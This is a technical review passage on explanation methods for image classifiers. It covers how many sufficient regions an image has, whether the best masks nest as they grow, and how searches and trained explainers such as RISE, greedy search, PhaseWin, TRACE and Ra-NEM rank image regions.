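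Carter and colleagues applied this method to a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.7 and the average pixel value as the replacement. When they grouped the subsets for the digit 4 from many pictures, they found eight clusters. One consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that no other digit contains. The subsets were usually not sufficient for a second network of a different design, although the two networks performed about equally well. Whether a region is sufficient therefore depends on the network as well as the picture.

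In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) counted the sufficient regions in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a VGG network and a 7 by 7 grid. A region counted if it kept at least 90% of the original class probability and no smaller part of it did. Their main method was a beam search, which starts with the cells that an attribution map rates highest, adds one cell at a time to each candidate region, and keeps only the best few candidates at every step. A second method tried combinations of the ten highest-rated cells.

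The next table adds up the paper's percentages for pictures with at least two distinct regions.

| Search | Regions share no cell | Regions share at most one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ten cells | 11% | 13% |
| Beam search, 3 candidates | 13% | 26% |
| Beam search, 15 candidates | 18% | 31% |

The wider beam search found more such pictures, so even the last row may be too low. However, another table in the paper contradicts these figures. For the widest search, that table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per picture and 2 as the most common number, whereas according to the percentages, 79% of pictures have exactly one. The paper's summary follows the higher figures, giving about two regions per picture without overlap and five with an overlap of one cell. The lower figures agree better with the roughly 30% in the Oregon State retrospective and are the safer basis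 for a conclusion.

These counts also depend on what replaces the removed cells. Shitole and colleagues used black. When they used blur instead, they could explain more images with a region of any given size, which they attribute to the false edges that black cells create.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes structured attention graphs, which show several regions at once. A graph starts with three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Each branch removes one cell at a time, shows the class probability at each step, and ends when the probability falls below 40%. In a study, 60 engineering students in three groups chose which of two partly hidden pictures the network would score higher. Those who saw a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS maps and 5.3 for Grad-CAM maps, where guessing would give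 5. Students without any explanation averaged 57%.

A single map therefore gave these students no measurable help in predicting what the network would do. Showing more than one region doesn't fully explain the graph's advantage, because another group that saw the three regions without the rest of the graph did significantly worse than those who saw all of it. The full graph shows the scores of many partly hidden pictures, which is close to what the students were asked about.

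Newer work still looks for several regions per picture. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same 90% definition to superpixels with ResNet50, blurring those outside the set, and collects as many sufficient sets as its beam search finds. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the best set of $k$ regions need not be the first $k$ in a ranking built one region at a time. Their method, TRACE, searches directly for a set of $k$ superpixels. In each round it samples many such sets, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their superpixels more likely to appear in the next round.

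On ResNet-101, with 64 superpixels per image, starting a ranking from a TRACE set raised the average insertion score for correctly classified images from 0.8407 to 0.8478. The deletion score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1301 to 0.1420. The improvement in insertion shows that the step-by-step ranking missed a better order, but a search can do that even when the best sets nest, so the result doesn't show that they fail to nest.

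An image can have several sufficient regions even if its best regions nest as the preserved area grows. Suppose four regions each add 0.25 to the score and a set needs 0.50 to be sufficient. Any of the six pairs is enough, but because the score is additive, the best sets can still nest. Nesting fails only when the best region at a small size is not part of the best one at a larger size. Measuring how often that happens requires comparing the masks themselves.

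### Measuring the overlap and allowing for noise

For two areas $a < b$, a simple measure of nestedness is the share of the smaller mask that lies inside the larger one:

$$C(a,b) = \frac{\sum_u \min\big(m_a(u),\, m_b(u)\big)}{\sum_u m_a(u)}$$

The value is 1 if the larger mask contains all of the smaller one and 0 if they don't overlap. In the four-region example, the share of A inside BC is 0, and the share of BC inside ABC is 1. The share of A inside ABC is also 1, so a sweep that skipped the two-region mask would miss the reordering. Large gaps between areas, such as the one from 20% to 40%, can hide changes in the same way.

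A mask that covers a randomly chosen 80% of the picture contains 80% of any smaller mask on average, so a $C$ of 0.8 would not be evidence of nesting in that case. The corrected value $(C - b)/(1 - b)$ is 0 when $C$ equals the chance level $b$ and 1 when nesting is complete. It can still overstate nesting, because two masks can exceed chance just by covering the same object.

The optimiser may also cause a low value. Two searches at the same area can produce different masks, as repeated runs of SEAMS did to some extent. The remedy is to repeat every search, perhaps five times, from different starting masks. These have to be varied deliberately because Fong and colleagues always start from a mask that preserves the whole picture, and identical runs would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

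The researcher can then compare the overlap between masks of different areas with the overlap between masks of the same area from different runs. If the masks nest, a 20% mask should contain about as much of a 10% mask as a 10% mask from another run does, or more. The invented values below show how to interpret the two overlaps together.

| Overlap between runs at 10% | Share of 10% masks inside 20% masks | Likely reading |
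|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | The masks nest, apart from noise |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | The preferred region changes with area |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | The search is unstable, or several regions are about equally good |

In the last case, the researcher can compare the runs' target scores. Runs that end with clearly lower scores are failed searches, and the researcher can discard them. If the runs settle on two or three different regions with nearly equal scores, the image probably has more than one region that is sufficient on its own.

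Overlap alone can't settle the second case, because an optimiser may make the same mistake in every run. A stronger test forces the larger mask to include the smaller one and searches for the best way to fill the remaining area. If the forced search scores as well as the free one, an equally good nested mask exists, and the free search found a different one. If it scores lower by more than the spread between runs, requiring nesting lowers the score. In the four-region example, forcing A into the pair gives at most 0.50, while the free choice gives 0.80. Both searches need the same number of starts, or the one with more will have an advantage.

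These repeats are practical for a sample of pictures. Six areas with five runs each take 30 searches, and forcing each mask to fit inside the next larger one takes another 25. At the 6.1 seconds that Karimzadeh and colleagues measured for one dense mask, a picture would need between five and six minutes. Another check needs less computation because it avoids the optimiser. Dividing the picture into 12 superpixels gives only 4,096 possible sets, so the researcher can score all of them and find the best one at each size. The answer is exact for those superpixels, but a coarse division can merge parts that would change places on a finer one.

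## Computing one complete ordering for an image

A complete ordering has to serve every preserved area at once. If the best sets don't nest, the order is a compromise between them. One way to judge it is the average target score as the regions appear one by one:

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{P_t}, \qquad P_t = \{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the order and $P_t$ contains the first $t$ regions in that order. In the four-region example, the best order is B, C, A, D, with an average of 0.7125. The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four regions to about $10^{89}$ for 64.

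For a small number of regions, there is an exact method that doesn't try every order. Whichever region comes last, the regions before it must be in their own best order. Let $V(S)$ be the highest total score that any order of the set $S$ can collect. Then

$$V(S) = f_S + \max_{i \in S} V(S \setminus \{i\}), \qquad V(\emptyset) = 0$$

In the example, $V(\mathrm{BC})$ is 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, $V(\mathrm{ABC})$ is 0.95 + 1.00 = 1.95, and $V(\mathrm{ABCD})$ is 0.90 + 1.95 = 2.85, which is four times 0.7125. The method scores every set once, which takes 4,096 runs of the classifier for 12 superpixels but about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64, so finer divisions need an approximation.

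### Averaging the scores of random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, gets a ranking without any search. As Gu and colleagues describe it in their paper on TRACE, RISE draws many random masks, runs the classifier on each masked picture, and adds up the masks, weighting each by its score. If each region stays visible with probability $p$, the value of region $i$ after $N$ masks is

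$$A_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_{S_j}\,\mathbf{1}[i \in S_j]$$

where $S_j$ is the set that mask $j$ keeps, and the indicator is 1 if the set contains region $i$ and 0 otherwise. With enough masks, $A_i$ approaches the average score of all masked pictures in which region $i$ is visible. In the four-region example, we can calculate these averages exactly.

| Chance that a region is visible | A | B | C | D | Resulting order |
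|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.425 | B, C, A, D |
| One quarter | 0.462 | 0.413 | 0.375 | 0.220 | A, B, C, D |

When half the regions are visible, the averages happen to give the best order, but when only a quarter are visible, B and C rarely appear together, so A moves from third place to first. The ranking therefore depends on a sampler setting, even when the image and classifier stay the same.

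Neither row of the table shows that B and C work as a pair. Suppose another score starts at −0.03 and adds 0.28 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.29 for C and −0.01 for D, regardless of which other regions are visible. Apart from rounding, its averages match the first row, but it gives B and C together only 0.60 instead of 0.80. An average combines a region's effect on its own with its effect alongside other regions, and the two can't be separated. Redundancy causes a different error. If either of two regions is enough for a high score, both get high averages and may rank first and second, although the second adds nothing once the first is visible.

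RISE needs only the classifier's outputs. Its masks don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process many at once. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* timed RISE at about 51 seconds per image with one mask at a time and about 4 seconds in batches of 100 masks. Grad-CAM took about 0.1 seconds.

### One map for masks of every size

Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, optimise a single map through masks of many sizes together. The map has one unrestricted value per pixel. A Gaussian blur smooths it, and a soft maximum over each neighbourhood then restores some of the contrast. From the smoothed map $\tilde m$, the method makes 20 masks:

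$$m_k(u) = \sigma\big(\tilde m(u) - t_k\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A high threshold $t_k$ leaves only the highest values of the map visible, and lower thresholds reveal more. The method chooses the thresholds so that the mask sizes rise in steps of 5% of the image, up to 100%. It measures size as the average of the *squared* mask values, so a uniform mask of 0.5 counts as 25%. Every change to the map changes these sizes, so a numerical solver recomputes the thresholds each time.

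The insertion version of the loss is simply

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} f(\hat{x}_{m_k})$$

where $f$ is the class logit. A deletion version hides the selected pixels instead and minimises the sum of the scores, and a third version adds the two losses. None of them needs a size penalty. A single mask can raise the score by growing, but here the sizes are fixed, so the optimiser can only change which pixels appear early.

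The masks nest because the sigmoid function $\sigma$ always increases. If $t_a$ is higher than $t_b$, then $\sigma(\tilde m(u) - t_a)$ is lower than $\sigma(\tilde m(u) - t_b)$ at every pixel. For example, if four pixels have map values of 3, 1, 0 and −2, a threshold of 2 gives them mask values of 0.73, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.02, and a threshold of 0 gives 0.95, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12. Lowering the threshold makes every pixel more visible and keeps the pixels in the same order.

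The method assumes this nesting, so its masks aren't evidence that the classifier's best regions nest. Singh and Namboodiri justify the assumption by arguing that a region considered important should stay important when other parts of the image are also visible. In the four-region example, region A breaks this rule, but a loss that covers all sizes would still favour the compromise B, C, A, D.

The masks also differ from those of I-GOS, which scales one mask down in equal steps and so makes the whole selected region fainter, whereas shifting the threshold makes the region smaller. However, the loss doesn't directly require mask values close to 0 or 1, so the masks become sharp only if the optimiser spreads the map's values far apart. In the example, the third pixel is half visible at a threshold of 0.

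Singh and Namboodiri tested their method on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (objects in 10 and 100 classes). They used two convolutional networks and 200 optimisation steps with the combined loss. The table gives the average score as pixels appear minus the average score as pixels disappear, so higher is better. The other methods are Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network.

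| Pictures and network | Saliency as a Schedule | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet8 | 0.463 | 0.476 (guided backpropagation) |
| MNIST, VGG16 | 0.549 | 0.542 (plain gradient) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet8 | 0.443 | 0.365 (guided backpropagation) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.615 | 0.469 (guided backpropagation) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet8 | 0.490 | 0.350 (guided backpropagation) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.391 (guided backpropagation) |

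(The paper prints two of these values with a stray fourth digit. The table uses the difference between the printed insertion and deletion scores.)

The method clearly leads on CIFAR but not on MNIST, where Integrated Gradients has much better insertion scores with both networks. The method should have some advantage, because its combined loss is close to the quantity in the table. But the search replaced hidden pixels with blur and the test replaced them with noisy interpolation from the visible pixels, so the maps didn't depend entirely on one replacement.

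The comparison doesn't show whether optimising all sizes together is better than optimising separate masks, because it includes no other mask optimiser. Singh and Namboodiri place their ImageNet maps beside those of iGOS++ and extremal perturbations, but give no scores for them. The method also takes a lot of computation. With the combined loss, each step processes 40 masked pictures, so 200 steps require about 8,000 runs of the classifier, each with a gradient.

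### Adding the best region at each step

Greedy search builds an ordering one region at a time. It scores each region alone and keeps the best, then repeatedly adds the remaining region that scores best together with those already kept, until the whole image is visible. For $n$ regions, this takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions.

In the four-region example, greedy search makes 10 evaluations. It starts with A, which has the highest score alone, at 0.40. It then compares AB, AC and AD, chooses AB at 0.50, adds C and finishes with D. The order A, B, C, D averages 0.6875, while the best order averages 0.7125. The search never scores B and C as a pair because it has already chosen A.

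A different objective can avoid this mistake. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, describe one that combines sufficiency and necessity:

$$F(S) = f_S + f_U - f_{U \setminus S}$$

where $U$ is the set of all regions. The first term is the score with only $S$ visible, and the other two give the fall in the score when $S$ is hidden from the whole picture. For the first choice, the values are:

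| Region | Score alone | Fall when hidden | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Greedy search now starts with B. It then adds C, because $F(\mathrm{BC})$ is 1.30 and $F(\mathrm{AB})$ is 1.25, and ends with the best order. Hiding B from the whole picture reveals the effect of combining B with C, which B's score alone does not. The search may still miss the best order in other cases, and each candidate requires two runs of the classifier instead of one.

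Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, applied greedy search to image classifiers with a more complicated objective. It adds up four quantities with equal weight:

- the confidence of a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty
- the variety of the selected regions, measured by the distances between their internal features
- the similarity between the features of the visible part and those of the target
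- the dissimilarity between the features of the hidden part and those of the target

The search starts from regions built using an existing attribution map, rather than from a plain grid. The map ranks small patches, and each region consists of patches with neighbouring ranks, so patches in the same region may be far apart in the image.

Greedy search improved both scores on 600 bird photographs when it started from maps made by HSIC, a method that measures statistical dependence between random masks and the classifier's output. Insertion rose from 0.684 to 0.726, and deletion fell from 0.065 to 0.061. On two collections of faces, insertion rose by only 0.006 and 0.001. Without a starting map, the insertion score on the birds fell as the grid became finer, from 0.690 with 49 patches to 0.616 with 100 and 0.581 with 196. A finer grid allows better orders, so the search probably failed to find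 them, perhaps because a small patch on its own shows little about the combination it belongs to.

The four parts also make the ranking harder to interpret. On the Celeb-A faces, variety alone gave an insertion score of 0.562, close to the 0.575 for all four parts. The two similarity measures without variety reached only 0.362. Variety doesn't measure the target score, so a region's rank in this method reflects more than the evidence for the class.

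Chen and colleagues supported the search with a guarantee for submodular functions. A set function is submodular if adding a region to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If the function also never decreases as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a given number of regions. They claimed that their objective meets both conditions, assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation.

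The target score itself need not meet them. In the four-region example, C adds 0.15 on its own but 0.60 once B is visible. The two-sided objective has a deeper problem, which Gu and colleagues identified in their work on PhaseWin. With $F$, a region gains the same amount whether it comes first or last:

$$F(\{e\}) - F(\emptyset) = F(U) - F(U \setminus \{e\})$$

Both sides equal the score of $e$ alone, minus the score with nothing visible, plus the drop in score when $e$ is hidden from the full image. In a submodular function, the gain from adding a region never increases as the set grows. If the gain is the same whether the region is added first or last, it must be the same at every point in between, so each region adds a fixed amount. The guarantee therefore applies to $F$ only when the regions don't interact, and in that case sorting them by their individual gains already gives the best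 sets.

This proof doesn't directly cover all four parts of the 2024 objective. *Less is More* (2025), a later version of the method that shares only its main title with the earlier paper, states that it assumes neither submodularity nor a score that never falls. Greedy search may still work well in practice, but its results then have no proven minimum quality.

### Fewer evaluations and better starting sets

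PhaseWin is designed to keep most of the quality of greedy search without rescoring every region at every step. In each phase, it scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best one, and compares the gains of the others with that region's gain. Regions with gains close to it enter a pool, those with very small gains drop out, and the rest are left for the next phase.

Suppose the two cut-offs are 40% and 15% of the best gain (invented figures). In the four-region example, with the plain score as the objective, A has the best gain, 0.40, so the cut-offs are 0.16 and 0.06. B (0.20) enters the pool, C (0.15) waits, and D (0.05) drops out. PhaseWin then recalculates gains only for promising regions from the pool, within a window of 16 candidates in the main classification tests. If a recalculated gain is too small compared with the standard, the phase ends.

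Under certain assumptions, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square. The regions must fall into groups that carry similar evidence, the first region from each group must bring most of that group's gain, and the number of groups must not grow with the number of regions. The theory also assumes that $F$ never falls when a region is added. The four-region example violates this, because adding D to A lowers $F$ from 0.55 to 0.50. Dropping regions is also risky, because a region that does little at first may matter later in combination with others. Gu and colleagues therefore set the lower cut-off so low that regions rarely drop out.

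The tests of PhaseWin used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each network, with each image divided into about 50 superpixels. The networks included ResNet-101, an ordinary convolutional classifier, and CLIP RN101, which has a similar architecture but was trained to match images with captions.

| Method | ResNet-101: insertion | Deletion | Evaluations | CLIP RN101: insertion | Deletion | Evaluations |
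|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 | 0.463 | 0.123 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 | 0.653 | 0.065 | 1,737 |
| PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 | 0.598 | 0.067 | 951 |

PhaseWin saves nearly half the evaluations but lowers the insertion score by about 0.025 on ResNet-101 and about 0.054 on CLIP RN101. Both searches score far better than RISE with many fewer runs, although RISE isn't designed to optimise these scores.

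Gu and colleagues, whose later paper introduces CoPAIR and TRACE, report that the loss compared with greedy search is concentrated in images where the superpixels cut one piece of evidence into several fragments. CoPAIR therefore starts with larger pieces. It gathers 64 superpixels into about 16 groups of neighbours, scores each group alone, and tries all pairs among the best 14, which takes about 107 evaluations in total. It normally chooses the best pair, but takes a single group if one scores almost as well. It then orders the superpixels inside its choice greedily, keeps only as many as it needs to reach 80% of the choice's score, and returns the others to the pool. Greedy search or PhaseWin then orders the remaining superpixels.

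If we treat each region of the four-region example as a group, CoPAIR finds B and C at once and produces the best order. But a large group can mix part of an object with background, and a search over pairs could still miss three regions that work only together.

TRACE repeatedly samples sets of exactly $k$ superpixels and favours the members of the best sets, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. Each superpixel has a weight $\theta_i$, which starts at 0. To draw a set, TRACE adds random noise to every weight and takes the $k$ superpixels with the highest totals. In the classification tests, it drew 32 sets of eight superpixels in each of five rounds, so it evaluated at most 160 of the roughly 4.4 billion possible sets.

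After each round, TRACE keeps the seven sets with the highest scores and calculates the share $\hat p_i$ of them that contain superpixel $i$. It mixes in a little of the average share, $k/n$, and updates the weight:

$$\tilde p_i = 0.95\,\hat p_i + 0.05\,\frac{k}{n}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow 0.3\,\theta_i + 0.7\,\log\frac{\tilde p_i}{1-\tilde p_i}$$

After the first round, a superpixel that appears in six of the seven best sets has a weight of about 1.06, and one that appears in none has a weight of −3.55. The draws depend on the exponentials of the weights, so the superpixel with the higher weight is about 100 times as likely as the other to be chosen first for a new set.

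This may concentrate the search too quickly. Each random set contains one eighth of the superpixels, so even if the seven best sets were picked at random, about 39% of the superpixels would appear in none of them. A useful superpixel could get a very low weight because the first round never combined it with the right other superpixels. TRACE returns the best set it has scored, with no guarantee that it is the best possible. If the user wants a full order, TRACE orders this set as CoPAIR does and passes it to greedy search or PhaseWin.

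### Results with the new starting sets

The next table shows results for correctly classified ImageNet pictures with about 64 superpixels each. The evaluation counts include the search for the starting set.

| Method | ResNet-101: insertion | Deletion | Evaluations | CLIP RN101: insertion | Deletion | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
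| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 | 0.704 | 0.075 | 3,390 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 | 0.569 | 0.050 | 1,790 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.815 | 0.163 | 1,490 | 0.669 | 0.078 | 1,670 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520 | 0.638 | 0.075 | 1,760 |

Greedy search needed almost twice the 2,080 evaluations that the formula gives, probably because the two-sided objective scores both the visible set and the rest of the image.

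CoPAIR helps most clearly on CLIP RN101, where PhaseWin with CoPAIR matches the insertion score of full greedy search using about 40% as many evaluations. On ResNet-101, the gains are small, and CoPAIR followed by greedy search is slightly worse than greedy search alone.

Every starting set also makes deletion worse, by as much as 0.03 on CLIP RN101. CoPAIR and TRACE choose their sets only for the score they preserve when shown alone, so hiding those regions first need not lower the score much. If we subtract deletion from insertion, as Singh and Namboodiri do, plain greedy search is the best method on ResNet-101, with 0.711 against 0.706 for TRACE followed by greedy search. On CLIP RN101, only CoPAIR followed by greedy search beats plain greedy search, with 0.629 against 0.622. Gu and colleagues claim that the new methods set the state of the art for faithful orderings, but these results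 support that claim only for insertion.

A larger starting set reduces the problem. On 500 images with CLIP RN101, raising TRACE's starting set from 8 to 20 superpixels lowered the deletion score from 0.072 to 0.058 and the number of evaluations from 3,565 to 3,221. The insertion score hardly changed.

The choice of the starting set matters as well as its size. On 100 images with the vision transformer CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search alone had an insertion score of 0.839. Starting the search from random sets lowered the score to about 0.826, while starting from TRACE's sets raised it to 0.872.

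Strong searches can also produce high scores for classes that the classifier didn't predict. Gu and colleagues took pictures that ResNet-101 had misclassified and ordered the regions to favour the true class. At the best point along each order, the probability of the true class averaged 0.776 with greedy search and 0.364 with RISE. These orders may show which regions caused the errors, since hiding those regions restores the right answer. But a search that tries thousands of combinations can find one that scores well by chance, so a high score alone doesn't show that the network normally uses those regions.

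### Optimising the evaluation curves for each picture

Metric-Driven Attributions directly optimizes the insertion and deletion curves used for evaluation. As Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learn to Rank*, the method searches separately for each image to find the order and size of patch changes that give the best results on these curves. It was designed for vision transformers and works on their patches, so its maps are coarse, and each new image requires another long search.

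If the search finds a good order, the map will score well on those curves almost by definition. Optimizing for the curves is legitimate because they record how the classifier responds, but they can't then provide independent evidence that the map is faithful. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to greedy search and Saliency as a Schedule.

### Choosing between an order and a set

A full order is the right output when the reader doesn't yet know how many regions to look at, or wants to compare results across many sizes. The reader can also use it to find a small set that keeps the target score above a threshold, such as 0.7, by revealing regions in order until the score passes it. In the four-region example, the order B, C, A, D gives the smallest such set, BC, while the greedy order A, B, C, D gives ABC.

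A set of fixed size is better when the size is known in advance, as when a doctor will inspect three marked areas of a scan. The search can then give up quality at every other size. In the example, even the best order doesn't begin with the best single region. Finding a set also takes less computation. TRACE needs about 160 evaluations for one size, so even a dozen searches would take fewer than the 2,080 given by the formula for greedy search.

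The best evidence for this saving comes from models that answer questions about pictures rather than from classifiers. Gu and colleagues tried to correct 270 wrong answers from one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by hiding part of each picture. A single set from TRACE corrected 255 of them, with about 165 evaluations each. Greedy search corrected 268 but needed about 4,092 evaluations each, and it was counted as successful if any point along its order gave the right answer.

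Sets of different sizes should be checked for overlap before they are joined into a ranking. On the 100 pictures with CLIP ViT-L/14, only 43% of the top four superpixels from TRACE's sets of eight were also in its sets of four. Gu and colleagues conclude that a larger set doesn't simply add regions to a stable core. They don't report how much two sets of the same size overlap when the random seed changes, so the difference could also come from the random search.

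When it is unclear whether to report a set or an order, a researcher can compute both for a sample of images and compare the score of the best set of $k$ regions with that of the first $k$ regions in the order. If the scores are close, the order loses little at that size and gives more information. If the set scores much higher, as BC does (0.80, against 0.50 for AB, the first two regions in the greedy order), the researcher should report the set or repeat the ordering with that set at the front.

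## Training a network to predict masks or rankings

The searches described so far start again with every new picture. An amortised explainer is a second network, trained once, that takes a picture and returns a mask or an attribution map in a single pass. During training, its output is used to hide part of each picture, the unchanged classifier scores what remains, and the gradient passes back through the classifier to the explainer's weights. The loss can be much the same as in a search for one mask, but the optimiser adjusts weights shared by all pictures instead of a separate mask for each.

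Training a network saves time only if there are enough pictures to explain. Ra-NEM, the ranking network that Møller and colleagues developed, took 700 seconds to train for ResNet50 and then 0.003 seconds per picture. In the same tests RISE took 9.2 seconds per picture, so Ra-NEM was faster overall for more than 76 pictures. A trained explainer is far quicker than a search for a video or a whole test set, but slower for a single misclassified photograph.

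### Networks that predict one mask

Dabkowski and Gal trained an early network to predict masks in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) describes its loss as favouring a high class score on the visible part of the image and a low one on the hidden part, and penalising large or ragged masks. iGOS++ later used the same two score requirements to optimise a mask for each image separately.

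Stalder and colleagues extended the idea to photographs that contain several kinds of object. Their Explainer returns a separate mask for every class at once. During training, the masks of all classes that people labelled as present merge into a target mask $m$, which takes the highest value at each pixel. The masks of the absent classes merge in the same way into a second mask, $n$. The loss has four terms:

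$$L = L_{\text{class}}(m) + \lambda_e L_{\text{ent}}(1-m) + \lambda_a L_{\text{area}}(m, n) + \lambda_{tv} L_{\text{tv}}(m, n)$$

The classification term is low when the classifier, given only the target region, assigns a high probability to each labelled class and a low one to the rest. The entropy term is lowest when the classifier, given the picture with that region hidden, spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The last two terms penalise mask area and roughness. Because $n$ appears only in these penalties, they push the masks of absent classes towards zero.

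The area term adapts the sorted list that Fong and colleagues used, but allows a range of sizes. The earlier mask of five pixels, sorted from high to low, is (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). If it must keep at least one pixel and at most three, the first value falls short of 1 by 0.1, and the last two exceed 0 by 0.2 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.4 divided by 5, or 0.08. The second and third pixels add nothing. A separate penalty on the average mask value favours smaller masks within that range.

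The Explainer's masks distinguish well between classes. For test photographs that contained a cat, a VGG-16 classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73% on the whole picture, 61% when only the Explainer's cat region was visible, and 6% when only its dog region was visible. With Grad-CAM, the cat and dog regions gave 44% and 9%. When Stalder and colleagues trained their own architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 loss, the two regions gave 73% and 59%, so the "dog" masks left most of the cat visible. This tests the loss but not Dabkowski and Gal's original system, which could not handle several classes in one picture.

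The Explainer learns from human labels, not the classifier's predictions, so when the classifier is wrong, the masks show evidence for the true class rather than the reason for the classifier's answer. Stalder and colleagues accept this because their classifiers made few errors on the training pictures. In one example, the mask for "train" included the tracks. This mask alone doesn't show that the classifier uses tracks, because the Explainer trained on the same photographs and could have learned to associate trains with tracks itself. But the other methods also marked the tracks, and some of them, such as Grad-CAM, have no training stage in which to learn that association.

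### Why sorting a predicted mask is not enough

A mask's pixel values can be sorted into a ranking, but a loss that scores a single mask per picture doesn't compare pixels within the visible region or within the hidden region. In the four-region example, suppose a network correctly selects B and C, with mask values of 0.99 for B, 0.98 for C, 0.02 for D and 0.01 for A. D's slightly higher value than A's is an accident of training, but it makes the sorted order B, C, D, A, which has an average score of 0.6625, compared with 0.7125 for B, C, A, D.

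Learning a ranking requires a loss that scores masks of many sizes. Saliency as a Schedule does this for one picture with 20 thresholds. But sorting has no useful derivative. A small change in the values usually leaves the order the same, so the derivative is zero, and when two pixels do swap places, the mask jumps. Two ranking networks from 2026 avoid this problem in different ways.

### Ra-NEM: a random size and a noisy order

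Ra-NEM builds on the Neural Explanation Mask framework, whose earlier versions predicted one set of important pixels. The explainer takes feature maps from several depths of the frozen classifier and enlarges them step by step to full resolution. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the whole picture, record its top class $c$, and let the explainer turn the feature maps into one value $a_i$ per pixel.
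2. Draw a size $k$ between 1 and the number of pixels, $d$.
3. Add noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to every value, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is called Gumbel noise.
4. Keep the $k$ pixels with the highest totals and replace the others with black, blur or noise, chosen at random.
5. Run the classifier again and adjust the explainer to raise the probability of $c$.

For a picture $x$, the loss at one draw is

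$$\ell = -p_c\big(\hat{x}_T\big), \qquad T = \mathrm{top}_k(a+g)$$

where $\hat{x}_T$ is the picture with only the pixels in $T$ visible. Møller and colleagues use six values of $k$ per picture and need no penalty on area, because $k$ fixes it.

The noise makes step 4 equivalent to drawing pixels one at a time without replacement, with each remaining pixel's chance proportional to $\exp(a_i)$. TRACE draws its sets of superpixels the same way. For example, if three pixels have the values 2, 1 and 0, the pixel with value 2 has a 67% chance of being drawn first, and the two highest-valued pixels are the first two drawn, in either order, 70% of the time. The other 30% of draws test different pairs, so training can raise a pixel that was ranked too low. As the gaps between values grow, the draws follow the order more closely.

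The mask that reaches the classifier contains only zeros and ones. To compute the gradient, the software uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the jump at the cut-off with a smooth curve, $\sigma(a_i + g_i - t)$, where $t$ is the value of $a_i + g_i$ at the cut-off. The slope is 0.25 at the cut-off, 0.10 two units away and 0.007 five units away. Each training step therefore mainly changes the scores of pixels that are close to entering or leaving the set. Changing $k$ moves the cut-off through the whole order.

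Møller and colleagues argue that optimising the insertion curve also optimises the deletion curve, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the least important pixels first, keeping the highest-ranked $d - i$ pixels after $i$ removals. The usual deletion curve removes the most important pixels first, so it records scores for different sets. With the order B, C, A, D, insertion records the scores of B, BC and ABC before the whole picture, while the usual deletion curve records those of ACD, AD and D. Ra-NEM's loss includes only the insertion scores, so it trains the order for sufficiency at every size but does not directly train it for necessity.

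### How well a few random sizes estimate the curve

Let $Q$ be the average target score along the whole insertion curve and $\hat{Q}$ the average at $n$ randomly chosen sizes. For sizes drawn without replacement, the Hoeffding–Serfling inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat{Q} - Q| > t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(1-f_n)\,R^2}\right), \qquad f_n = \frac{n-1}{d}$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores on the curve. Møller and colleagues print $R$ without the square. That can't be right, because $t$ and $R$ have the same unit, and switching from fractions to percentages would change the bound. The slip is harmless for probabilities, whose range is at most 1, because the printed bound is then looser than the correct one. With logits the range can exceed 1, and the printed bound can promise too much.

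Even the correct bound is of little use for only six sizes. With $R = 1$ and $t = 0.2$, it gives 1.24, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 184 sizes.

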